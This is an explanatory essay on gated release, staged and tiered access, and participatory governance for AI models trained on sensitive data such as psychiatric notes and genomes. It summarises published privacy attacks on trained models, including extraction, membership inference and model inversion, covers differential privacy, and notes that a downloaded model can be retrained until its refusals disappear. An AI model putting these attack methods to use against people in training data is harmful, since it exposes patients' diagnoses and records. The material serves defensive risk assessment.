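# Gated Release and Participatory Governance for AI Models Trained on Sensitive Human Data

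## What is released, who gets access, and what can go wrong

Gated release means giving an AI model, or the data behind it, only to people who meet some condition, which may be as light as ticking a box or as strict as passing a committee's review. Participatory governance gives the people described by data, or their communities, a part in decisions about that data. Both matter most when developers train models on sensitive human data, such as health records, genomes, brain scans, therapy conversations, and recordings of voices and faces. Sharing such a model can help doctors and researchers who didn't build it. But the model can also retain information about the people in its training data, and others can use it for purposes those people never had in mind. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to release the model, in what form, and to whom.

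### An invented model

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a language model on the psychiatric notes of 100,000 patients to summarise long histories or flag patients who may be close to relapse. Colleagues elsewhere ask for a copy of the model.

Researchers use the word artefact for anything a project can release, and the hospitals could release at least six kinds. The raw notes contain names, dates, diagnoses and whatever the patient told the psychiatrist. De-identified notes omit names and other direct identifiers, but a reader may still be able to work out who a note is about if it describes, for example, a village's only vet. Linking a record back to its subject in this way is called re-identification. Synthetic notes are texts that a model writes to resemble the real ones. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without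 the hospitals' involvement. A query service keeps the weights on the hospitals' own computers and lets outsiders send in text and read the model's reply. Finally, the hospitals could publish only results, such as how often the model predicted a readmission correctly.

How these releases rank from dangerous to safe depends on who receives them. Synthetic notes can repeat real sentences if the model that generated them memorized some. A query service open to the internet may expose more than sharing the weights with three vetted researchers would.

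### From closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) presents a six-level scale that is a common starting point. The scale draws on generative AI systems publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | The psychiatric model at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no word that the system exists | Only hospital staff use it |
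| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time, with research on harms between the steps | Two partner clinics first, universities a year later |
| Hosted | A web page or similar interface on the developer's servers | A clinician types a question and reads the answer |
| Cloud-based (API) | A connection through which other software sends queries and sometimes adapts the model | A clinic builds the model into its records system |
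| Downloadable | The weights | A researcher runs the model on her own machine |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Anyone can read the notes |

The fully open system in the last row includes its training data, so the hospitals could reach that level only by publishing their patients' notes. In practice, the most open option for sensitive data like theirs is a downloadable model.

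Whether to gate access is a separate decision from how to provide it, since a developer can set conditions on hosted, cloud-based or downloadable access. Solaiman considers gates unreliable for downloads, because approved users can send the file to someone else, but still thinks they are a barrier worth having. Plans to delay a release can also fail. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with a hosted version and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

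A single scale from closed to open also combines several separate choices. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, describe access by which part of the model is available, what a user may do with it, and which group the user belongs to. The hospitals could let a regulator inspect the weights, let university researchers adapt the model through a service, and show the public only results, all at the same time. Setting different conditions for different users or parts of the model is known as tiered access. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that access to a released model also depends on money, computing power and skill. A rural clinic without suitable hardware therefore gains little from a free download that is valuable to an insurance company.

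### Why nobody can recall the weights

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Until then, debate among AI developers had mostly concerned which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use. Structured access lets people use the model without giving them the file. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls.

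Someone who downloads the psychiatric model runs it on her own machine, so the hospitals cannot see her prompts, refuse them, or correct a fault they discover later. She can retrain the model until any built-in refusals disappear. She can also copy the file, and if she deletes her copy at the hospitals' request, the other copies still work. With a query service, the model runs on a computer that the hospitals control. They can log or decline each question, cap the number of questions per user, change the rules later, or turn the machine off.

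Engineers have tried to bring some of that control to downloaded models, for instance by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key. Shevlane describes several such methods and judges them less secure than offering the model as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard a model whose weights are public.

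Shutting down a service stops future answers but does nothing about those already given, and a user who has saved enough of them can train an imitation. Shevlane also concedes that running a service may cost more than many academic labs can afford. But a service does let its operator repair the model. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental-health apps, warns that a user's disclosures may remain in a model's weights after she deletes her account, and that nobody can reliably remove them without costly retraining. The operator of a service can at least retrain the model and replace the old version. If the weights are already on other people's computers, the old version stays in use beside the new one.

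### Four harms

Researchers use the term "downstream harm" for any harm that results from using an artefact after its release, no matter who causes it. With sensitive data, this harm takes at least four forms, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The most familiar risk is disclosure, where the artefact reveals something about a person whose record went into it. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., 2026) trained a language model on 378,035 family-medicine notes from 26,948 patients, then prompted it as an outsider might. When the prompt contained the details in an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor, practice), 95.9% of the outputs repeated text from that patient's notes. When it contained only facts an acquaintance might know, such as age and occupation, the outputs revealed sensitive diagnoses barely better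 than chance. The notes were identifiable, so the result may overstate the danger for a model trained on de-identified ones. But the attack needed only prompts, not the weights, so a query service without filters could leak in the same way.

A model can also expose people whose data was never used to train it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical university hospital that trains a model to recognise depression and anxiety disorders from the recorded voices of volunteer patients. An insurance company obtains the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. The insurer can then estimate a caller's mental health even though she has never been a patient at the hospital. In theory she could refuse to let the insurer process her voice, but in practice her application would then fail. Nobody knows how accurate such a model would be on hotline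 calls. Poor accuracy would not protect her much, since a wrong prediction can also raise her premium.

A model can contribute to discrimination against a group without disclosing a fact about anyone. On their project's web page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider the same model being used in software that evaluates job interviews. The software might never mention depression and only give lower scores to candidates who speak slowly and in a flat voice, but people with depression would then get fewer jobs as a group. A rejected candidate would have no leaked record to complain about and would probably not know why she was rejected.

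Another risk is that data will be used beyond what participants agreed to or could have expected. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia shared recordings of electrical brain activity from more than 14,000 patients, collected in the early 2000s, as an open resource for research. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that several developers have since trained general-purpose brain models on these recordings, including Emotiv, a company that works in neuromarketing and consumer wellness. The archive was open, so the developers could get the recordings without a security breach. When the paper was written, no one had shown that such a model can reveal whose recordings it was trained on. If this use is wrong, it is because recordings from a seizure clinic went to a marketing business, and it would be wrong even if no patient were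 ever identified.

Privacy techniques address disclosure but do little about the other three harms. De-identification weakens the link between a record and a name. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one patient's data can change the trained model. But the pattern that connects a flat voice with depression comes from thousands of patients, and a private training method is supposed to keep it, since a model without it would be useless to the clinic as well as to the insurer. (Differential privacy does blur patterns that only a handful of people share, which gives some protection to a single family, for example.) Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier assume that both the data and the model in their example are perfectly anonymous, and the insurer can still do everything described above. They also argue that anonymity can make matters worse, because European data protection law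 ties personal data to the purpose of its collection but does not cover data that is no longer personal.

European law applies when someone uses a model to estimate a named person's health, which could be a reason to punish the insurer and leave the model unrestricted. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that control has to start with who possesses the model, because people rarely discover such estimates, can seldom prove them, and often have to consent to them to get a job or a flat. Their argument is persuasive for a model that is mainly good at detecting mental illness, but weaker for one that does little more than tidy up discharge letters.

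Restricting access also harms people, though the harm is harder to see. Kembery and colleagues list applications that nobody builds, safety research that comes too late, and decision-making concentrated in a small group. If the hospitals keep the psychiatric model to themselves, outsiders cannot check whether it serves some patients worse than others.

### Being told, being asked, deciding, refusing

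One objection to structured access is that it leaves power with whoever runs the service. Shevlane accepts this but denies that open release solves the problem. A person who downloads a model can use it as she likes but gains no say over how anyone else uses it. People use "democratisation" for two different things, wide use of a model and a shared say in how it is used. Sensitive data adds a further problem, because the patients whose notes trained the model may never use it.

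Participatory governance is meant to give them that say, but how much they get varies widely. Scholars usually arrange the amount on a scale, which *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) traces to earlier work such as Arnstein's ladder of civic participation. The scale in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) runs from informing people, through consulting them and treating them as partners, to empowering them to decide.

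For the psychiatric model, the hospitals inform patients by sending a letter that says they will release the weights. They consult patients by surveying them on a question the hospitals have already framed, perhaps whether companies should get access as well as universities. The hospitals read the answers but make the decision themselves. Patients share the decision when they have votes, for example four of the nine seats on the committee that approves each release. They hold a veto when every release needs the agreement of a patients' council.

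That scale has no separate step for a veto, which is stronger than a vote in one way and weaker in another. Four members out of nine can be outvoted every time, whereas a council with a veto cannot be overruled. But a veto can only block a release. The council cannot make the hospitals share the model with a charity it admires, and it can influence the conditions of a release only by refusing until they improve. Both arrangements count as co-governance, meaning that the community shares or holds the power to decide rather than only giving advice.

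Organisers often blur these degrees. *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2021), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes people's frustration when they are told they will shape something and then find the consultation very limited. Participation may also be limited even when organisers mean well. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) argues that a "participatory ceiling" restricts how much power people can gain by intervening directly on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks. The ceiling may be higher for a model built from one hospital group's notes, because it has a known set of patients and a narrower range of uses. Even so, a patients' council would not represent the caller on the insurer's hotline or the candidate in the job interview.

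Release arrangements differ in who decides (the developer, a committee, a regulator or the patients), what they check (the applicant, the purpose, the artefact itself or its later use), and what they can undo. Hospitals that post the weights behind a tick-box decide alone, check only a click, and can undo almost nothing. Hospitals that run a query service, with a log of every question and a patients' council that can close it, have higher costs and more people to persuade, but they can still reverse their decision.

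## How a trained model can reveal the people in its training data

Suppose the hospitals train the psychiatric model twice, once with a patient's notes and once without them. If the two models respond differently when someone enters her notes, the first has memorised something about her. Memorisation is standardly defined by this comparison. A single pair of models is weak evidence, because chance in training can also make their responses differ. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, therefore trained 200 models on random halves of a dataset. For each patient, they compared the hundred models trained on that patient's records with the hundred trained without them.

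Even a carefully trained model memorises some of its training data, though careless training makes this worse. If a thousand patients have the same common illness, leaving one out changes little, but if only one patient has a certain combination of symptoms, the model can learn about it only from her. Knolle and colleagues cite earlier work by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a model must memorise some of these unusual cases to reach the best possible accuracy. People with rare conditions are therefore more exposed than others, through the same memorisation that makes the model more useful.

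Outsiders can exploit memorisation in several ways, which require different kinds of access to the model. Some need only the text it produces. Others need its weights or its confidence scores, which are the numbers it attaches to its answers (a 78% chance of pneumonia, for example).

| Method | What the outsider needs | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text output and a suitable prompt | Passages from training records |
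| Membership inference | All or part of a person's record, and usually confidence scores | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | Some facts about a person, and text output or scores | A missing fact, such as a diagnosis |
| Model inversion | Confidence scores or, for the strongest versions, the weights | A rough or exact reconstruction of a training record |

### Records that come back out

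Early results on extraction were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They inserted invented patient names into a public collection of hospital notes that contained no real ones, then trained BERT on the notes. They then gave the model the invented names of 27,906 patients and had it rank possible diagnoses for each.

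The rankings were scored by AUC, which here is the chance that a diagnosis the patient has ranks above one she does not have. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. One version of BERT scored 0.614, and putting the patient's name at the start of every sentence in the training notes raised this only to 0.616. Ranking diagnoses by how common they were, without using the model or the name, scored 0.926.

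Lehman and colleagues warned that BERT is poor at generating text, that names were rare in these notes, and that other models might leak more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of model in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They fine-tuned Llama 3, meaning they trained it further, on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. When they prompted the model with the openings of those records, it reproduced 3,192 identifying items: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Their example of a leaked name is a doctor's signature, so we cannot tell from the count how many patients an outsider could have named.

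De-identifying the records first would have removed many of these items, but not all. In 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes, reviewers found 30 identifiers that an automatic detection tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details that fall outside the standard definition of protected health information, including histories of substance use and a patient's remark about a father's death.

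The model reproduced more of a record when the outsider already had more of it. With a prompt of 50 tokens (words or fragments of words), 2.29% of outputs contained a run of 30 tokens copied from the record, compared with 28.17% with a prompt of 500 tokens. Some of that text was predictable, since Llama 3 matched 7.24% of the records even before fine-tuning. And someone who holds 500 tokens of a patient's notes already knows a lot about her. The experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues is more worrying in this respect, because the details in an appointment reminder were enough.

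Stopping training early is only a partial remedy. In a second model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned, copying rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Models trained on DNA can also reproduce their training data. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 100 random 64-letter DNA sequences among 1,000 training sequences. They recovered every planted sequence from Evo, a large model, in all three tests on real genomic data, even when a sequence appeared only once. From another model, DNABERT-2, they recovered 9% to 17%. Their method ranked candidate sequences by the models' own scores, which a query service does not have to reveal.

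In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered training sequences without using scores. They had a successor model, Evo 2, continue short stretches of DNA many times and looked for continuations that agreed with one another. Of 888 groups of similar continuations, 85 matched at least 500 letters of a training sequence. Stricter checks left 22 recoveries from 14 distinct regions. Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a model might produce a match without having memorised it. When the researchers discarded recoveries with a 99% identical relative in the collection that supplied the prompts, 11 remained. Lowering the threshold to 98% left four.

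Neither study extracted a patient's genome. The recovered DNA came from plasmids and from viruses that infect bacteria, and the planted sequences were random. Nemecek and colleagues note that nobody can replace a genome and that relatives share much of it, so a leak of human DNA would be harder to repair than most. The US National Institutes of Health has already made a rule on sharing models because of this risk.

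### Finding out who was in the data

Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about records from their training data than about new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) describes the basic attack, in which an outsider enters a record and uses the model's output to judge whether that record was in the training set. If every training record came from patients with one disease, identifying a person's record as part of the set also reveals their diagnosis. For the psychiatric model, it would reveal that the person had been a psychiatric patient at one of these hospitals.

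Some researchers think the danger is overstated. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference attacks are a threat only if they are almost always right and the data meets strict, often improbable conditions. For instance, if a dataset covers only part of a population, people can plausibly deny what an outsider infers about them. But the review accepts that being in a dataset from a mental health study or an addiction programme can be sensitive in itself. The objection is therefore much weaker for a model trained on psychiatric notes than for one trained on a whole region's blood tests.

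Average accuracy is a poor measure of the threat. An employer might test 10,000 job applicants, 100 of whom are in the psychiatric training data. One method identifies 60% of those 100 but also wrongly flags 40% of the other applicants, giving 60 correct matches and 3,960 false ones. A second method identifies only 5% of the 100 but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the others, giving five correct matches and about one false one. On a test with equal numbers of people in the training data and people outside it, the first method would be 60% accurate and the second 52.5%, but only the second is reliable enough for the employer to act on its results.

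Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends false-positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and criticises earlier work for accepting rates between 3% and 40%. At 0.1%, one simple attack in that paper identified no members. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), this measure also fits European data protection law, where the test is whether someone is reasonably likely to single a person out.

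Averages also hide differences between patients. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined seven clinical datasets of medical images, heart recordings and health records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random groups of patients, then measured how well an attack could use the models' confidence to tell which had been trained on a given record. They scored each patient by the attack's highest score on any of her records, since one success is enough to reveal that she was in the training data. Across all patients, the attack looked little better than guessing, but it was almost perfect for a small number of them.

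Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin photographs, about one in ten patients had an AUC of 0.95 or above with a larger, more accurate model, compared with none with a small model. Risk was also uneven across patients, and Knolle told Physics World (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*) that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." In emergency department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared among the most exposed 1% of records more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Black patients were over-represented in that group by 31% and cancer patients by 18%.

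Those scores measure how exposed a patient is, but an ordinary outsider cannot train 200 models and might do worse. Knolle and colleagues therefore also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using one borrowed model for comparison and no specialised hardware, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart, although a real attacker could have the same advantage. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed even to an attacker who knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

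### Membership inference on language models

Developers of large language models often use each document only once in the initial training, which leaves a weaker trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test a strong attack. Under typical training conditions, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating the data raised the AUC for one model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At the lowest false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes did worse after later passes, so the rise in AUC may overstate the added danger.

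The psychiatric model would probably resemble the repeated case, since developers usually fine-tune clinical models on small datasets over several passes. Even so, published tests on health records have found weak signals. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports limited but measurable leakage. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 patient histories from inside and outside the training data of a health-record model and found no statistically significant difference. Both results are for groups of patients, so a few individuals could still be highly exposed, as Knolle and colleagues found in other kinds of model.

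A model that passes a test for extraction may still fail a test for membership. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' attack most strongly marked as training data, 713 were training data. They could not realistically extract any of the 713. Even the easiest would take an outsider more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The hospitals would have to run both tests before releasing a model.

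### Inferring a diagnosis or rebuilding a record

Tonekaboni and colleagues studied EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. They gave it the beginning of a history, removed any code directly related to a sensitive condition, and checked whether the condition appeared in what the model generated. Age alone revealed little, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. With the first 50 codes, the AUCs rose to 0.72 to 0.75. Using those 50 codes and a threshold, the researchers marked 202 patients as having a mental health condition. About 72% of them did, but the method found only 11% of all the patients with such a condition.

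A model can guess a diagnosis correctly without leaking a patient's record. One history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. Another described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who briefly visited the emergency department, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated. Nothing in the prompt clearly justified that prediction, so it might have come from this patient's own record.

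Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again to test whether the model had memorised an individual or learned a general pattern. If a small change in age makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorised an individual. In the two cases they plot, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar age, which suggests a general pattern. They still advise extra caution with patients over 85 and with diagnoses that occur only once in the data, because leaked information about these patients is easier to trace to them.

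Tests for memorisation will not detect the risk from predictions that rest on general patterns, such as the insurer's estimates about its callers.

Model inversion uses a trained model to infer the data it was trained on. Fredrikson and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2014 with a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) notes that how much an outsider can recover depends heavily on their access to the model, and cites recent work in which training samples could be fully reconstructed from the weights. The paper's own attack identifies which groups of patients a clinical model was trained on. This can be sensitive if the patients come from a small study or have a rare subtype of cancer.

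### When a patient comes back

Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues found that when a model assesses a patient whose earlier records helped to train it, its predictions can shift towards her earlier state of health. If her old heart recordings were normal, the model may be less likely to detect a new heart attack.

Predictions shifted significantly for a substantial share of later records. The shifts were small on average but sometimes large, and their frequency depended partly on the type of model. In emergency department records, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) gave significantly different predictions for 2.25% of 65,402 later records, compared with 0.04% for a simpler logistic regression. In other datasets, some predictions changed by more than 70 percentage points, and some changed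 more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. In simulated clinical use, the models missed significantly more new conditions in patients whose data they were trained on.

Gated release does not prevent this, because the harm occurs when an authorised doctor uses the model on the hospital's own patients. De-identification even makes the harm harder to remedy, because once the names are removed, the hospital cannot easily tell which returning patients it should assess without the model.

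### Differential privacy

Developers can limit memorisation during training, usually by capping how much any one record can change the weights at each step and then adding random noise. They can use differential privacy to quantify the protection this gives.

Let D be a dataset that includes a certain patient, and D′ the same dataset without her. M is the training process. Because training is partly random, M(D) could turn out to be any of many possible models, and S stands for any set of them. The process is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

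Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Adding or removing one patient can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell whether she was in the data.

The limit on an attacker follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that the patient was in the data. If she was, the probability of that conclusion is the true-positive rate. If she was not, it is the false-positive rate. Putting these names into the definition gives

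true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The attacker's method appears nowhere in the derivation, so the limit holds even for someone who has the weights and everyone else's records.

Suppose δ is close to zero, and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so the attack can identify at most 2.7% of members. A positive result can also multiply the attacker's odds that the patient was in the data by at most 2.72. If the attacker first put the probability at 1%, the odds can rise from 1:99 to 2.72:99, which is a probability of about 2.7%.

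| ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest probability after a positive result, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 97% |

At ε = 8 the multiplier is about 2,981, so the guarantee is extremely weak. A model trained at that level may still resist known attacks, but only testing can establish that.

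The hospitals should also set δ far below 1 in 100,000. At that value, a process that published the complete notes of one of the 100,000 patients, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition, because each patient would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exposed.

They must also decide whether the guarantee covers one note or one patient. If ε is 1 for each note, it can reach 8 for a patient with eight notes, and psychiatric patients often have many more. Knolle and colleagues audited seven datasets and found that risk fell as ε became smaller. But at ε = 1 some patients' risk exceeded the limit, because the guarantee covered single records and they had contributed several. Nemecek and colleagues report that the usual guarantees also weaken for genomes when relatives' records resemble one another.

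Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) call differential privacy the strongest possible protection for training medical imaging models, since it limits both membership inference and reconstruction. It also makes models less accurate. Nemecek and colleagues describe earlier work in which it was the only technique tested that gave a formal guarantee against memorisation, but it made the model less useful. In another study they describe, it measurably weakened models that predict traits from genomes. The loss depends on the data, the model and ε, so the hospitals would have to train the psychiatric model at several values of ε and compare the results. They should check rare conditions separately, because if a model needs to memorise unusual cases to handle them well, limiting memorisation is likely to reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need the protection.

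### What a query service can prevent

A query service's clearest advantage is against attacks that need the model's weights, including the strongest forms of model inversion. It can also make membership inference harder by returning text without confidence scores, but a doctor may reasonably want to know whether the predicted risk of relapse is 51% or 95%. Limits on the number of questions would obstruct attacks that need many outputs, such as the one by Mao and colleagues, who aimed to collect 9,000 in each standard run.

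Other leaks remain possible. The membership attacks that Knolle and colleagues studied need only one query about the target record, which looks like ordinary use. Extraction needs only text output. A filter can block names and dates, but it will have trouble catching a description that identifies someone, such as "the village's only vet". Users can also still infer a person's attributes from general patterns, because making such predictions is often the purpose of the service.

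Knolle and his co-authors want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model and to control access strictly, according to the Technical University of Munich (2026). The assessment matters most before anyone exports the weights, because hospitals cannot recall them if researchers later discover a better attack. Some secure research environments therefore check models before allowing them to be exported.

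## Staged and tiered release

Testing a model before release can show how it responds to known attacks, but not everything people will do with it. In staged release, a developer therefore gives the model to a small group first, observes how they use it, and then decides whether to give more people access. Developers often combine staging with tiered access, which gives different groups different levels of access and can be permanent.

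### How staging works

The hospitals might first offer the psychiatric model to clinicians at two partner clinics for six months, through a query service. Hospital staff would search the logs for replies that repeat sentences from the training notes and for questions about named people, and would ask the clinicians to report bad summaries. Before starting, they would write down the requirements for letting universities join. For example, no reply may identify a patient, and the summaries must be as accurate for rare conditions as for common ones. If the model doesn't meet these requirements, the hospitals can retrain it, keep access as it is, or close the service.

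Any of these steps can go wrong. Clinicians at friendly clinics may use the model so carefully that problems appear only when less careful people get it. The observation period may be too short. Solaiman found no standard length and notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If the hospitals write the test after seeing the results, they can adjust the test to fit the results. If the first group receives the weights, one leak can end the staged release, as happened with Stable Diffusion and later with Meta's language model LLaMA.

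The developer usually applies the test itself, although it has a stake in the result. It also chooses the early users, who may not report bad findings for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose these users instead.

### GPT-2

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. The company had trained four versions, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI released them over nine months. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), came out in February, followed by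 a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

The public stages differed in model size but had the same audience, because anyone could download each version once it was released. During this period, four research organisations also worked with OpenAI, either under a non-commercial contract or through a secure interface to the larger versions. They studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its text.

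OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and attributed this to press coverage. The people involved seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff found only a few explicit plans for misuse and saw no one clearly sharing malicious code.

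This is decent evidence about amateurs who discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about anyone else. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, who had the most resources to misuse the model. They also knew that several governments had experimented with it.

While OpenAI held back its full model, other people were rebuilding it. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated it but decided against publishing after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and argues that staged release depends on coordination, because one developer's delay protects nobody if another publishes an equivalent model. By November, OpenAI accepted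 that motivated people could replicate its results whether or not it released the full model.

This objection is weaker for a model trained on private records. Nobody else has the notes of the hospitals' 100,000 patients, so the hospitals can keep those patients' information private whatever other developers do. But they cannot stop another hospital group from training a similar model on its own notes and selling it to an insurer.

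Starting with a small model is also riskier when the concern is privacy. Knolle and colleagues found that larger models can expose more patients, so a small psychiatric model could pass every test and the hospitals would still learn little about the full one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited the initial release of its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, by audience rather than by model size. It offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites these abilities as the main reason for withholding the model from the public. Anthropic chose to restrict access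 even though its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it.

Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests, according to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the system card. The company later expanded the group of partners (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*). On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

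The staged release ended in tiered access, with the public getting less than the partners had. When a user asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity or biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also released the model behind Fable 5 with fewer safeguards as a new version of Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos for security rather than privacy, which affects what a delay can achieve. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) supports the restriction and explains that it was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. Once a company repairs a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against the repaired software. OpenAI similarly hoped that, in the months before it released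 the full GPT-2, the public would become more sceptical of what they read. Psychiatric patients cannot prepare in this way, because they cannot change their histories before the model reaches more people. A delay helps them mainly if the hospitals use it to discover a problem.

### When staging is worth the delay

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that discovery. Suppose full release of the psychiatric model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but a harmful model causes a one-time loss of 200 once fully released. If the hospitals start with a limited stage, the first period's benefit is only 4, and a harmful model causes a loss of 20. They detect and withdraw 60% of harmful models during this stage, then fully release all other models in the second period.

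Let p be the probability that the model is harmful. Immediate release is then worth, on average,

20 − 200p

With staging, the first period is worth 4 − 20p. In the second period, a harmless model brings 10, a detected one brings nothing, and a harmful one that the hospitals missed brings 10 − 200 = −190. Staging is therefore worth

4 − 20p + 10(1 − p) + 0.4p × (−190) = 14 − 106p

Staged release is worth more than immediate release when 94p is greater than 6, where p is the probability of harm, so p must be above about 6.4%. Below that, the hospitals lose more from the delay than they save by catching harmful models.

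If the first stage detects nothing, staging is worth 14 − 220p, which is worse than immediate release at every level of risk because the hospitals give up some of the benefit and a harmful model still gets out. If it detects 30%, staging beats immediate release only when the risk is above about 16%. At that level both plans do more harm than good, so the hospitals should use neither.

The hospitals could also keep access limited in both periods and withdraw the model if they detect harm in the first. With a 60% detection rate, this option is worth 8 − 30.4p.

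| Probability of harm | Immediate release | Staged release | Limited access throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.0 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 7% | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 15% | −10.0 | −1.9 | 3.4 |

With these numbers, staging is the best plan only when the risk is between about 6.4% and 7.9%. Above that, the hospitals should keep access limited. The range would be wider for a model with a longer useful life, because the hospitals would bear the delay once and then benefit from full release for years.

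Staged release therefore helps only to the extent that monitoring detects problems, and a 60% detection rate is probably optimistic for privacy leaks. Six months without a complaint would be weak evidence that the model is safe, because a membership inference attack can look like ordinary use, the attacker has no reason to disclose a success, and the patient may never find out. If the first users have the weights, the hospitals also have no logs to check.

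The hospitals could improve their chances of finding problems by asking researchers to attack the model during the first stage, but they can arrange most such attacks before anyone outside has access, at less risk to patients. A limited stage is more useful for finding problems that come up in everyday work. For example, a clinician who knows the patient may notice and report a summary that leaves out a suicide attempt.

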